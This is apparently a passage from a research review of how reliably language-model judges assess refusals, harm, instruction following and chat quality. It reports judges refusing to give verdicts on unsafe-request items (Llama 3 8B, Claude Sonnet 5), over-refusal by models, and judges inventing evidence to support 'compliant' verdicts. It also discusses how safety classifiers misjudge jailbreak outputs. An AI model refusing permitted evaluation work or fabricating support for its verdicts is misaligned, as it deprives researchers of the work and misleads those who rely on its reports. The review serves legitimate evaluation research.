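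Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) collected 7,040 human labels on answers to unsafe requests for *SORRY-Bench*. They counted an answer as fulfilling the request if it contained substantial content that directly helped, even if it opened with a warning or apology. By that standard, 30.4% of the answers fulfilled the request. Half of the answers were to requests the team had reworded, translated or encoded. The table shows how well some judges agreed with people on the 4,400 answers in the test set.

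| Judge | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned on human labels | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on human labels | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.72 |
| WildGuard (a safety classifier) | 0.61 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.53 |
| Llama Guard 2 (a safety classifier) | 0.39 |
| Keyword matching | 0.37 |

The fine-tuned judges had an advantage because they had trained on other answers to the same 440 requests. The general classifiers scored low partly because developers built several of them to flag unsafe content rather than to spot refusals.

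Reasoning before the verdict helps judges of mathematics and code, but here it lowered GPT-4o's kappa from 0.79 to 0.75 and Llama 3 70B's from 0.72 to 0.32. Llama 3 8B's kappa fell to −0.51 because the model often declined to give a verdict after seeing the unsafe request in its prompt, and Xie and colleagues counted each missing verdict as a disagreement.

Later studies have checked refusal judges on smaller samples. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks, tested judges on 200 answers from 32 models. GPT-4o matched the human consensus on 94.0% of them, and the fine-tuned judge from SORRY-Bench matched it on 90.0%. The two human annotators agreed on 90.5%. In *DDOR* (2026), a very small model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, matched the majority of three safety experts on 394 of 400 answers. It caught every refusal and wrongly labeled six other answers as refusals.

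Answers that are difficult for people tend to be difficult for judges too. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a panel of three judges matched the annotators on all 39 answers they had labelled unanimously, and all five of its errors were among the 11 on which they had split. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), WildGuard matched the human majority on 89.5% of answers to the XSTest prompts, and the disputed answers were partly compliant.

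*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) provides weaker evidence because it checked GPT-4o's refusal labels only against another model, Claude Sonnet 5. The two agreed on 95.2% of the answers that Claude judged, but Claude left others unjudged for safety reasons, and those may well have been the most sensitive.

A judge's errors can also fall mainly on a few models, which distorts comparisons between them. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), human annotators checked 500 responses that a small judge had labelled as refusals and found that 136 (27.2%) contained a substantive answer. Most of these errors came from models that write long, hedged and rambling text. The study measured a penalty from safety training, and correcting the judge's errors cut that penalty from 20.5% to 1.9% for FANAR-1.9B, the worst-affected model.

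### When refusals are rare

In *CompOrca*, Glass and Miron (2026) used LongCat-2.0, a large downloadable model, as a judge to look for refusals in OpenOrca, a collection of 4.2 million training examples. They ran it over the whole collection five times. Each pass flagged between 2.7% and 3.2% of the examples, but only 1.28% were flagged in all five. More than half of the flags from any single pass were therefore missing from at least one other pass, although any two passes agreed on about 98% of the examples.

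Glass and Miron defined refusal broadly, as any answer that withheld the requested content, including a statement that a passage did not contain the answer to a question. DeepSeek-V4-Flash usually treated such statements as compliance, even with the same prompt. It agreed with people on only 50.7% of 450 labelled examples, compared with 83.3% for a single pass of LongCat-2.0.

WildGuard caught 94.1% of the answers that people labelled non-compliant, but only 19.5% of its flags across the collection matched LongCat-2.0's unanimous labels. Based on Glass and Miron's figures, it flagged only about 5% of the answers that LongCat-2.0 passed unanimously, but these outnumbered the unanimous refusals by 74 to 1. Some of the extra flags may have been right, because people found non-compliance in 4 of 150 answers that LongCat-2.0 passed every time.

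### Should the model have refused?

XSTest pairs safe prompts with unsafe prompts that contain similar words, and the correct response depends on what the user intends. *CourtGuard* (2026) predicts that most disputes about XSTest will involve prompts that are safe but sensitive, such as some privacy questions.

Whether a refusal counts as needless also depends on the definition. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* counts a refusal as needless if the task is harmless, even when the text involved is sensitive. By that rule, a model that declines to translate a violent passage has refused needlessly. A company that bans violent content from its service might consider the same refusal correct.

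Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six judges 300 requests for advice or decisions in areas such as finance, hiring and visas, and 56 requests about violence and other overt harms. The judges labelled each request safe, unsafe or dual-use, meaning that it could serve good or bad ends. Individual judges labelled between 13% and 81% of the advice requests safe, but none labelled more than about 7% of the overt-harm requests safe.

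GPT-4o mini answered all the requests, and the six judges assessed each answer with yes-or-no questions on six criteria. The table shows their average agreement in English, followed by Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among several raters and corrects for chance much as kappa does.

| Criterion | Advice and decisions | Overt harm |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.8% / 0.40 | 95.5% / 0.90 |
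| Safety | 73.8% / −0.04 | 92.0% / 0.60 |
| Helpfulness | 90.1% / 0.19 | 90.2% / 0.78 |
| Warnings | 82.2% / 0.13 | 80.6% / 0.52 |
| Explanation | 77.1% / 0.54 | 77.2% / 0.52 |
| Cultural sensitivity | 85.4% / 0.19 | 53.8% / 0.03 |

The judges agreed on the safety of advice no more often than chance would predict. Results were similar in the other five languages, with alpha between −0.04 and −0.01. The French and Farsi figures for advice are identical on all six criteria, so one set is probably a copying error.

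The study has no correct labels, so it measures consistency and can't show which judge was right. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give it. GPT-4o mini rated every answer safe in every language. The two judges applied different rules, and the question "Is the response safe?" did not specify which to use.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also rewrote the advice in ten styles and found that judges often changed their verdicts. Some rewrites made a recommendation more cautious or more enthusiastic, which could reasonably affect its safety. Gemini 2.5 Flash made a clearer error. It rated a Hindi answer unsafe because it lacked warnings, but rated the English original safe even though the original also lacked them.

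### Does the judge follow the policy it receives?

A developer can write the policy into the judge's prompt. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 judges followed a policy given this way. The judges labelled requests in five languages as safe or unsafe, and professional annotators supplied the correct labels.

Removing the policy from the prompt changed accuracy by no more than about 2 points. The team then tried one policy that made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made any mention of a sensitive subject unsafe, including a neutral question about where to find help. On the multilingual requests, the judges changed an average of 5% of their verdicts, when they should have changed more than 15% under the new policies.

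When told that only ball sports were unsafe, most of the judges labelled every example correctly. But when the examples were harmful by ordinary standards, and therefore safe under the sports rule, the Claude models and Cohere's Tiny Aya got 15% to 45% of them wrong. In another test, the team replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "class 1" and "class 2" without changing the definitions, and the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to altered policies. They had evidently understood those policies, but the word "unsafe" seems to pull them toward the boundary they learned in training.

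Giving judges new facts had more effect than giving them new rules. Explaining recent slang and events in the prompt raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06 on 194 requests that depended on that knowledge, while irrelevant explanations made little difference. Alloula and colleagues warn that a judge that adapts easily is also more vulnerable to false information.

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested for the opposite problem, verdicts that change when only the policy's wording changes. The judges received records of AI agents' actions and a written policy, then gave a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". Three annotators confirmed that each rewording kept the policy's meaning, including its scope, exceptions and strictness. Because judges sometimes give different verdicts on identical prompts, the team also ran the same prompts several times and subtracted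 the rate at which verdicts changed. For comparison, it switched from a strict policy to a lenient one. All figures are percentages of verdicts.

| Judge | Changed on an identical rerun | Extra changes after rewording | Changed from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8 | 1.1 | 61.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 7.6 | 35.0 |
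| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3 | −0.8 | 59.0 |

Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed an extra 6% to 9% of the verdicts of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The paper reports 9.1% as the largest effect of any rewording, but its results include 10.4% for Gemini 3 Flash when only the sentence structure changed. Adding irrelevant details, such as a version number, changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. Some of these changes were in clear cases, which people had labeled the same way under strict and lenient standards.

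In Weng and colleagues' tests, judges seem to respond more strongly to real changes than to cosmetic ones, although the team concludes that they respond to both with "comparable strength". The lenient policy changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, and 515 of those 516 changes went from unsafe to safe. Rewording had a much smaller effect, and the team detected none for GPT-5.6 Sol, the only frontier model tested.

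Even if the changes went in the right direction, the judges may have changed too many or too few verdicts. Half of the cases drawn from that benchmark were ambiguous, meaning that their strict and lenient human labels differed. If the policy switch used the same mix of cases, about half of the verdicts should have changed, which would mean that DeepSeek-V3.2 changed too many and Claude Haiku 4.5 too few.

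The two studies are compatible. A lenient policy relaxes the whole standard, whereas Alloula and colleagues reversed the rules for particular subjects, probably the ones on which developers train their models most heavily. Judges seem to follow a change in strictness more readily than a change in what counts as harm.

### How harmful is the answer?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, examined answers to hostile prompts, which are designed to get around a model's safeguards. The researchers put 100 harmful requests from the safety benchmark HarmBench to four downloadable models, using five methods. People rated 6,642 of the answers from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers rated 2,370 themselves and hired labellers for the rest. They reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' ratings and agreed with 95% of them on whether the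 answer was harmful.

People rated only the answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. They found 1,437 of them harmful and 5,205 harmless, so StrongREJECT was wrong about nearly four in five. (The paper attaches the two percentages to the wrong groups.)

The researchers then tested four specialised judges on 2,746 of these answers, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each model and method. Guessing would score 50%. The judges averaged 53% or 57%, as the paper gives both figures. Their accuracy varied in three ways:

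- By tested model. The HarmBench classifier was right about 45% of the answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave to unaltered requests, and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Answers from smaller models were slightly harder to judge overall.
- By style of output. Hostile prompts can produce distorted text. On Llama's answers, the ability of a judge called JailJudge to rank harmful answers above harmless ones ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the method, where 0.5 is chance. A different pass mark would therefore not have helped much.
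- By scenario. Accuracy differed between subjects and between individual requests. On the 41 requests that were easiest to judge, the average was 70%.

Adding judges to the panel didn't solve the problem. On some requests the judges were almost unanimous and still wrong.

These errors can make an attack look more successful than it is. Researchers commonly count an attack as successful if a judge flags any of its answers. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, with independent errors, has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in 100. One method in the study made up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate, but it dropped to the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

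*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers per request before concluding that a model's safeguards failed, and multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision. A reported rate of 80% with a precision of 25% would become 20%. Precision differs between models and methods, so researchers need human labels for each combination they test. The study also recommends testing on the 41 requests that are easier to judge, and supplies 971 difficult answers for testing new judges. The easier set leaves out the harms that judges find hardest to recognise. The judges' 70% accuracy on it is probably also too high, because the study chose those requests by how accurately the same judges had assessed them.

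The title overstates how far the result applies. StrongREJECT had flagged every answer in the sample, so the study left out the many refusals that StrongREJECT had correctly passed, which other judges would probably have found easy too. The study tested four specialised classifiers but no general-purpose frontier model. It labelled an answer harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions would not have worked, so a judge that looked for usable instructions would disagree with some of the labels. Because nobody rated the answers that StrongREJECT had passed, the study doesn't show how many harmful answers it missed.

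### Which changes to the text move the verdict?

In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) describe a tool built at RAND, an American research organisation, that rewrites answers and checks whether the judge returns the expected verdict. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick on four benchmarks. In two of them, HarmBench and FORTRESS, the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on one answer. FORTRESS covers national security and public safety. The table shows the percentage of expected verdicts, averaged across the four judges.

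| Change to the text | FORTRESS | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (the same text again) | 83 | 68 |
| Layout only (blank lines, extra spaces or indentation) | 73–83 | 50–62 |
| Paraphrase | 58 | 72 |
| Longer version | 65 | 77 |
| Shorter version | 73 | – |
| Content rewritten so that the verdict should reverse | 50 | 63 |

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in layout disturb judges more than changes in wording. This holds on HarmBench but not on FORTRESS, where layout mattered little and paraphrases lowered the score by about 25 points. On HarmBench, the judges did not give the expected verdict on about a third of the unaltered texts, so layout can account for only 7 to 18 points of the shortfall there. The most worrying result is that the judges missed half of the FORTRESS answers whose content had been reversed.

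For AgentHarm, the third benchmark, the tool edited records of agents at work. Claude Opus 4.5 replaced Sonnet as a judge on this benchmark because Sonnet's scores often contradicted its reasoning. Opus missed 5 of 16 violations. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 2, but it wrongly flagged 4 of 16 acceptable records. In the fourth benchmark, PERSUADE, judges mark school essays from 1 to 6, and gave the expected mark only 37% to 53% of the time.

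Each benchmark contributed only 10 to 16 original items, so one item can move a judge's score on a test by up to 10 points. Llama 4 Maverick had the best average on both FORTRESS and HarmBench and cost the least, but the sample is too small to rank the judges with confidence.

### Why safety looks easy in some tests and hard in others

The tests differ in who set the labels, how clear the cases were and how many answers were harmful or refused.

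| Test | Who set the labels | Kind of case | Share refused or harmful | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DDOR* | Three safety experts | Did the model refuse? | 49% refused | Kappa 0.97 |
| SORRY-Bench | Six of its researchers | Did the model help with an unsafe request? | 30% helped | Kappa 0.79 for GPT-4o |
| *CompOrca* | One of its researchers, checked by a volunteer | Did an ordinary answer withhold content? | About 1% by unanimous judge label | WildGuard caught 94%, but few of its flags matched |
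| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | Its researchers and hired labellers | Was an already flagged answer harmful? | 50% harmful after balancing | 53–57% accuracy |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Nobody | Was advice on regulated subjects safe? | Unknown | Alpha −0.04 between judges |

A judge's measured accuracy depends most on how clear the cases are. A judge that got all of 900 plain refusals right and 55 of 100 borderline answers would be 95.5% accurate overall, but only 55% accurate on the borderline answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* was closer to a test of borderline answers alone, because it left out the answers that StrongREJECT had passed. Its results therefore do not necessarily contradict the high agreement that other studies report.

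A judge's measured accuracy depends on whether it applies the same rules as the labellers. Most judges in 2025 scored 86% to 91% on safety in RewardBench 2, where GPT-4o had set the labels using written rubrics. In Glass and Miron's study, a volunteer who had learned one researcher's labelling rules agreed with that researcher on 96.7% of 150 examples, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which applied a different rule, matched the human labels only about half the time.

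A refusal detector's flags are less reliable when refusals are rare, just as a judge's acceptance of a proof is less reliable when correct proofs are rare. In the balanced sample from *DDOR*, 97% of the answers the detector flagged were real refusals. If only 1 in 100 answers were a refusal and the detector kept the same error rates, about a quarter of its flags would be correct.

### Judging under one fixed policy

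Several of these failures appear only when someone changes the policy or its wording. A team that keeps the same judge, policy and prompt avoids them, and can measure the judge's remaining errors on its own labelled examples.

The fine-tuned Mistral 7B judge from SORRY-Bench agreed well with people, with a kappa of 0.81, and ran more than 20 times faster than GPT-4o. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* used a SORRY-Bench judge to answer the same question about different models and a different set of requests, on biosecurity. The judge's kappa with the human consensus was 0.80, almost the same as the 0.81 between the two annotators. Prompted judges can also benefit from a settled policy. A page of instructions raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's safety score on RewardBench 2 by 28 points.

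Even when the policy is fixed, the answers can still change, and hostile users look for answers that the judge will misread. The specialised judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* had fixed definitions of harm too.

A judge can also score well without using a team's policy if that policy matches the rules developers already train into their models. To check, the team can label cases where its policy departs from common practice and run the judge on them with and without the policy in the prompt. If the verdicts are the same both times, the written policy is having no effect.

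## Can judges tell whether an instruction was followed?

Unlike a safety policy, which covers every answer a model gives, an instruction sets requirements for a single answer. A user might ask for a friendly 200-word summary that never uses the word "cheap". A program can count the words and search for "cheap", but someone has to read the summary to decide whether it is friendly and covers the main points.

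In 2023, the best judge, GPT-4, usually detected when an answer missed the point of a request, but it did little better than chance on exact constraints such as forbidden letters. The best recent judges correctly judge most individual requirements but still make errors on disputed ones. Splitting an instruction into yes/no questions helps people agree with each other, and weaker evidence suggests that it also makes judges more accurate.

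### Which requirements code can check

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced IFEval, a set of prompts that contain only instructions a program can verify, such as ending an email with a postscript. *The Stability Trap* (2026) recommends using code for anything countable or searchable, including word limits, file formats and exact phrases, and judges only for requirements such as tone or complex grammar. It found that judges often agreed on a verdict while their reasons kept changing, and that they often made up evidence to support a verdict of "compliant". The study measured consistency, so it doesn't show how often the verdicts were wrong.

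Some requirements fall between the two groups. *The Stability Trap* suggests using a text search to check whether an answer mentions "Project X". That works if the user wants the exact name, but it would reject an answer that refers to the project in other words.

### LLMBar

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers in which one follows the instruction and the other doesn't. The 100 "natural" pairs come from existing preference datasets. The team removed or edited pairs in which the choice was a matter of taste.

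The other 319 pairs are "adversarial", meaning that the wrong answer looks good. In the largest group, the right answer is a weak model's reply to the actual instruction, and the wrong answer is a polished reply to a similar one. The team then ran four judges based on ChatGPT on each pair, with the answers in both orders, and dropped the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. This makes the set especially hard for ChatGPT. Two experts agreed on 75 of 80 sampled pairs.

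The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over both answer orders, so guessing scores 50%. Every prompt contained general rules, such as giving priority to whether an answer follows the instruction. In the second row, GPT-4 also wrote its own answer and a set of criteria for the instruction before judging. The last column covers 89 additional pairs with exact constraints.

| Judge | Natural | Adversarial | Exact constraints |
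|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 80.8 | 46.6 |
| GPT-4 with its own criteria and answer | 96.0 | 82.8 | 55.6 |
| ChatGPT | 81.5 | 30.6 | 28.1 |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 80.5 | 37.1 | 21.3 |
| Falcon-180B-Chat | 74.0 | 51.4 | 37.6 |

The weaker judges scored far below 50%, so they were systematically preferring the more polished answer rather than guessing. Two reward models did the same, scoring 31% and 38% on the adversarial pairs. Asking GPT-4 to reason before its verdict lowered its adversarial score from 80.8% to 76.6%, because it often reasoned in favour of the better-looking answer.

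These scores are now mainly of historical interest, and recent ones are hard to find. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer judges on LLMBar, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It ranked them by how often each chose correctly with the two answers shown in both orders, but reported only how this ranking correlated with their rankings on other benchmarks. The correlations were between 0.86 and 0.96, so judges that did well elsewhere tended to do well on LLMBar too.

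The closest substitute is the focus domain of RewardBench 2, for which Malik and colleagues adapted LLMBar's method of creating wrong answers by responding to an altered prompt. Even the weakest prompted judge scored 73% in this domain, so judges have probably become much better at noticing when a fluent answer responds to the wrong request.

### Why a forbidden letter is hard for a judge

The exact constraints in the last column of the table included using exactly 23 words, avoiding the letter "f", and making the 8th word "eggs" and the 17th "pepper". According to the prompt, meeting the constraint mattered more than quality. GPT-4's best score, 55.6%, is within the margin of error of guessing. The prompted judges in RewardBench 2 also did worst on this kind of constraint.

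*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows why. The instruction asks for two grammatical sentences without the letter "e", and the answer is "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." The words "near", "lone" and "tree" break the rule.

A language model receives text as tokens, which are often whole words, so it doesn't receive the letters of "tree" one by one. To check the answer, it has to recall the spelling of each of the 13 words, look for an "e", and keep track of the result. It can stop as soon as it finds one, but it has to check every word to confirm that there are none, and a single "e" is easy to miss in a 300-word answer. In pairwise judging, it may have to check two answers this way. The sentences also read well and sound like what the user wanted.

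One line of Python, `"e" in answer.lower()`, checks whether an answer contains an "e" in upper or lower case. The length of the answer makes no practical difference.

Two of Zeng and colleagues' other tests suggest that judges have trouble with more than spelling and counting. In one, the instruction asked for an unhelpful answer. GPT-4 chose correctly 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the prompt, but LLaMA-2 only 6% to 20%, apparently because it ignored the unusual request and picked the helpful answer. In the other, judges compared additions in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8. GPT-4 scored 21% with the basic prompt and 94% when it first wrote its own criteria and answer.

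The same help raised GPT-4's score on exact constraints by only 9 points. This makes sense, because a judge can check a sum against its own answer, but writing its own sentence without an "e" doesn't help it check whether someone else's sentence contains one.

### Where the code goes wrong

A program can also apply a rule in a way the user didn't intend. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) lists errors in its own checking programs. One program counted eight sentences in an answer with five sentences of prose and a block of code, because it treated full stops in the code as sentence endings. Another missed an acrostic, a text whose first letters spell a word, because the model had put those letters in bold. A third missed lists numbered in words because it looked only for digits.

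Developers can fix such errors once they notice them, for example by removing code blocks before counting sentences. After setting aside the known problem cases, the researchers independently rewrote the programs, and the two versions agreed on 99.98% of 25,000 checks. A language-model judge agreed with the programs on all 300 checks in a smaller sample, so judges don't fail at every exact constraint.

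Judges, like other checking methods, need someone to decide the details of an instruction and spell them out. The judge prompt in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026), for example, specifies that a word limit may cover the main text but not the titles, and that a forbidden word counts whether or not it has capital letters.

A judge that can run code could combine the two methods by deciding what the user meant and then having a program count. This should remove most spelling and counting errors, but not errors in understanding the instruction. None of these studies measured how much it would help.

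### Tests on single requirements

Many recent benchmarks have a judge check one requirement at a time. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested the accuracy of these verdicts on 3,486 cases in which an answer either met or failed to meet a stated requirement.

They collected requirements from existing benchmarks and had four strong models check all the requirements for an answer at once. They kept only the requirements on which the models disagreed, then asked about each of those separately. If the four models now agreed, the case went into the easy set. If they still disagreed, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the four models' arguments and decided. If these two agreed, the case went into the hard set. The table shows balanced accuracy in percent, so guessing scores 50%.

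| Judge | Easy (2,034 cases) | Hard (1,452 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | – | 84.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 83.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | – | 79.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.6 | 75.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 72.3 |
| GPT-4o | 84.4 | 56.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 55.7 |

GPT-4o, which many instruction-following benchmarks use as their judge, was not much better than guessing on the hard set. But the hard set leaves out every case where the four models agreed, so scores on it understate the judges' accuracy in ordinary use.

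The labels also limit how high a judge can score. The labelling method matched people's verdicts on 85.4% of disputed cases, so a judge that always agreed with people would score only about 85% on the hard set. Both o3 and Gemini 3 Pro scored roughly that. The score for o3 is probably too high because o3 helped set the labels. When Pan and colleagues tested o3 on disputed cases, it matched people's verdicts 79.9% of the time.

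Pan and colleagues conclude that instructions with several linked parts are the hardest to judge. Most judges had their lowest macro-F1 on these instructions, but that measure changes with the share of requirements that answers break. The judges' balanced accuracy on these instructions averaged 69% in the hard set, about the same as on instructions with a simple list of constraints.

Lee and colleagues had people label 653 requirements as met, partly met or not met. Answers met 555 of them, so a judge that marked every requirement as met would be right 85% of the time. The judges included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A judge with a strong overall score was not necessarily as reliable on the rarer broken or partly met requirements, which are the ones a developer most wants to find. Reasoning made the judges more accurate but not always more consistent.

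*SEQUOR* (2026) reports a more optimistic conclusion, that models can reliably judge whether an answer meets a constraint. It tested four judges on answers that models had written to either meet or break a given constraint. A model that breaks a constraint on purpose may do so more obviously than one that makes a mistake, so this test is probably easier than real use.

### Turning an instruction into yes/no questions

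*InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits 500 instructions into 2,250 yes/no questions. One instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, followed by a two-sentence summary. Its eight questions include whether there are exactly ten reviews from ten customers, whether each is one sentence long, and whether the summary captures the overall sentiment. A model's score is the share of all questions answered "yes".

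To test the method, three experts graded five models' answers to 50 of the instructions. They first gave each answer a score from 1 to 5, then answered the yes/no questions. Qin and colleagues used each set of grades to determine which of two models did better on each instruction, or whether they tied. Agreement among the experts, measured by a version of kappa for three raters, rose from 0.28 with scores to 0.53 with questions. Some of the increase may come from practice, because the experts always answered the questions after reading and scoring the same answers.

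That result concerns agreement between people. Qin and colleagues also had GPT-4 answer the yes/no questions, and it matched the experts' majority on 89% of them, compared with 84% for crowd workers. GPT-4 cost about $19 and the experts about $1,400. But the researchers didn't test GPT-4 without the questions, so the study doesn't show whether the questions brought its grades closer to people's. The 89% also isn't corrected for chance agreement.

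The more questions an instruction is broken into, the more likely a judge is to get at least one wrong. The harder instructions had about six questions each, and GPT-4 answered 87% of those questions correctly, so if its errors were independent it would get all six right only about 43% of the time. When Qin and colleagues used GPT-4's answers to compare two models on a single instruction, the result matched the experts' in 59% of cases, though the wrong model won in only 3%.

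Other studies have found mixed results on whether checklists help judges. Pan and colleagues found that judges were more accurate when they checked requirements one at a time rather than all together. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 12 points on instruction following in RewardBench 2 when it had a rubric for each prompt. But *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that checklists don't always improve automatic evaluation. Items that made it worse often overlapped with items people had written, so a human-written checklist may not help either.

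### Requirements that nobody wrote down

A list of questions covers only what its author thought to include. Ten nearly identical hotel reviews could pass all eight questions, although the user surely wanted some variety. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their questions cover only what the instruction states, not whether the answer is true or harmless.

Some questions still leave the judge with a subjective decision. Another InFoBench instruction asks for a questionnaire to help hotel guests write reviews, and one of the three questions used to check the response is whether the questionnaire is helpful. Qin and colleagues note that it is hard to agree on what "helpful" means, so a "yes" makes the result look more objective than it is.

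Counting every requirement equally can also hide a serious failure. *IF-RewardBench* uses the share of constraints met as one measure of an answer's quality. By this measure, a summary of the wrong document could score 80% if it met the constraints on length, format, tone and language and failed only the one on content. Developers can add a final question about whether the answer does what the user wanted, and give it more weight than the others. The judge has to read the whole answer to decide that, and people may disagree about it too.

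## Do judges agree with people on open-ended chat, writing and professional work?

For most chat, and for much writing and professional work, the ground truth is human judgment, and people often disagree. A judge's rate of agreement with people therefore means little without the rate at which people agree with each other on the same items.

Since 2023, language-model judges have matched individual people's choices on the best-known test of chat about as often as people match each other, and newer models have hardly improved on that. Results for writing and expert work vary much more. Across 20 sets of human ratings, GPT-4o's agreement with people ranged from better than a typical rater's to worse than chance.

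### What it means to match the human rate

*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) tests a way of planning written arguments and uses a language-model judge to compare the results. To check the judge, the researchers had 288 online participants make the same comparisons. Pairs of participants agreed 56.0% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The judge agreed with the majority of participants 72.0% of the time.

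The judge's 16-point lead over people overstates its advantage, because the judge is compared with the majority and people are compared with each other, and a majority is easier to agree with than an individual. Suppose that in every pair of arguments, 67% of people prefer one and 33% the other. Two people chosen at random then agree about 56% of the time (0.67² + 0.33²), but each of them matches the majority 67% of the time. On that assumption, the judge is 5 points ahead of a typical participant. The lead is larger if people were nearly unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on others.

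For a fairer comparison, the researchers also left out one participant at a time and checked whether the judge or that participant agreed better with everyone else. The judge did at least as well 84.1% of the time, so it could replace one of these participants without loss. But where people agree so little, one person's choice is a poor guide to the next person's, and so is the choice of a judge that does slightly better.

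A judge that agrees with people as well as they agree with each other is more reliable when human agreement is high. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) used 1,994 items with three human annotations each, and Cohen's kappa between people averaged 0.80. GPT-4.5 reached 0.81, GPT-4.1 0.79, and the small downloadable model GPT-OSS-20B 0.77. A judge that matches human agreement on material like this is reliable in the ordinary sense of the word.

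### MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena

Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 questions for MT-Bench, each with a follow-up. Ten questions fall in each of eight categories, including writing, roleplay, mathematics and coding, so the benchmark tests more than chat. They also sampled 3,000 votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 judged both sets, and the weaker GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 also served as judges.

Their best-known result is that GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Both figures leave out every comparison in which either side called a tie. The table shows the figures with and without ties, and its last two columns are calculated from the vote counts.

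| Comparison | Agreement, ties counted | Agreement, ties left out | Share of comparisons left without ties | Both chose the same winner, share of all comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person, MT-Bench | 66% | 85% | 64% | 54% |
| Two people, MT-Bench | 63% | 81% | 66% | 54% |
| GPT-4 and a person, Arena | 64% | 87% | 63% | 55% |
| GPT-3.5 and a person, Arena | 54% | 83% | 51% | 42% |
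| Claude-v1 and a person, Arena | 53% | 84% | 48% | 40% |

The MT-Bench rows cover the opening questions. On the follow-up questions, with ties counted, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and two people agreed with each other 67% of the time, so GPT-4's small lead disappears by that measure.

Leaving out ties removes about a third of the comparisons even between two people, although labellers were told to use the tie button sparingly. It also makes indecisive judges look better. Zheng and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted a tie whenever the judge's verdict changed with the order. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 often changed their verdicts, so leaving out ties dropped many of their least reliable ones. Without ties, the three judges look almost equally good on Arena votes. Across all votes, GPT-4 chose the person's winner 55% of the time and Claude-v1 only 40%.

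Two people agree with each other less often than each agrees with the majority, so Zheng and colleagues also compared individual people and GPT-4 with the majority vote. Excluding ties, individual people matched the majority 90% of the time, and GPT-4 matched it 85%.

That comparison has the opposite fault, because each person's vote is part of the majority. The vote counts suggest that most of these questions had only two or three voters. When two people disagree, the calculation gives each of them half a point, so a person's score is halfway between the rate at which two people agree and 100%. Halfway between 81% and 100% is 90.5%, so the 90% restates the 81% and isn't evidence that people judged better than GPT-4.

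### Newer judges of chat

The 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested in 2026 scored close together on MT-Bench, and the best only equalled GPT-4's 2023 score. There is little room to improve, because if two people agree 81% of the time, even a judge that always sided with the majority would agree with an individual at most about 89% of the time.

The benchmark's age also limits what these scores show. The answers came from six 2023 models, ranging from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which often repeated itself. Many comparisons were therefore lopsided, whereas most developers now need to compare two good answers.

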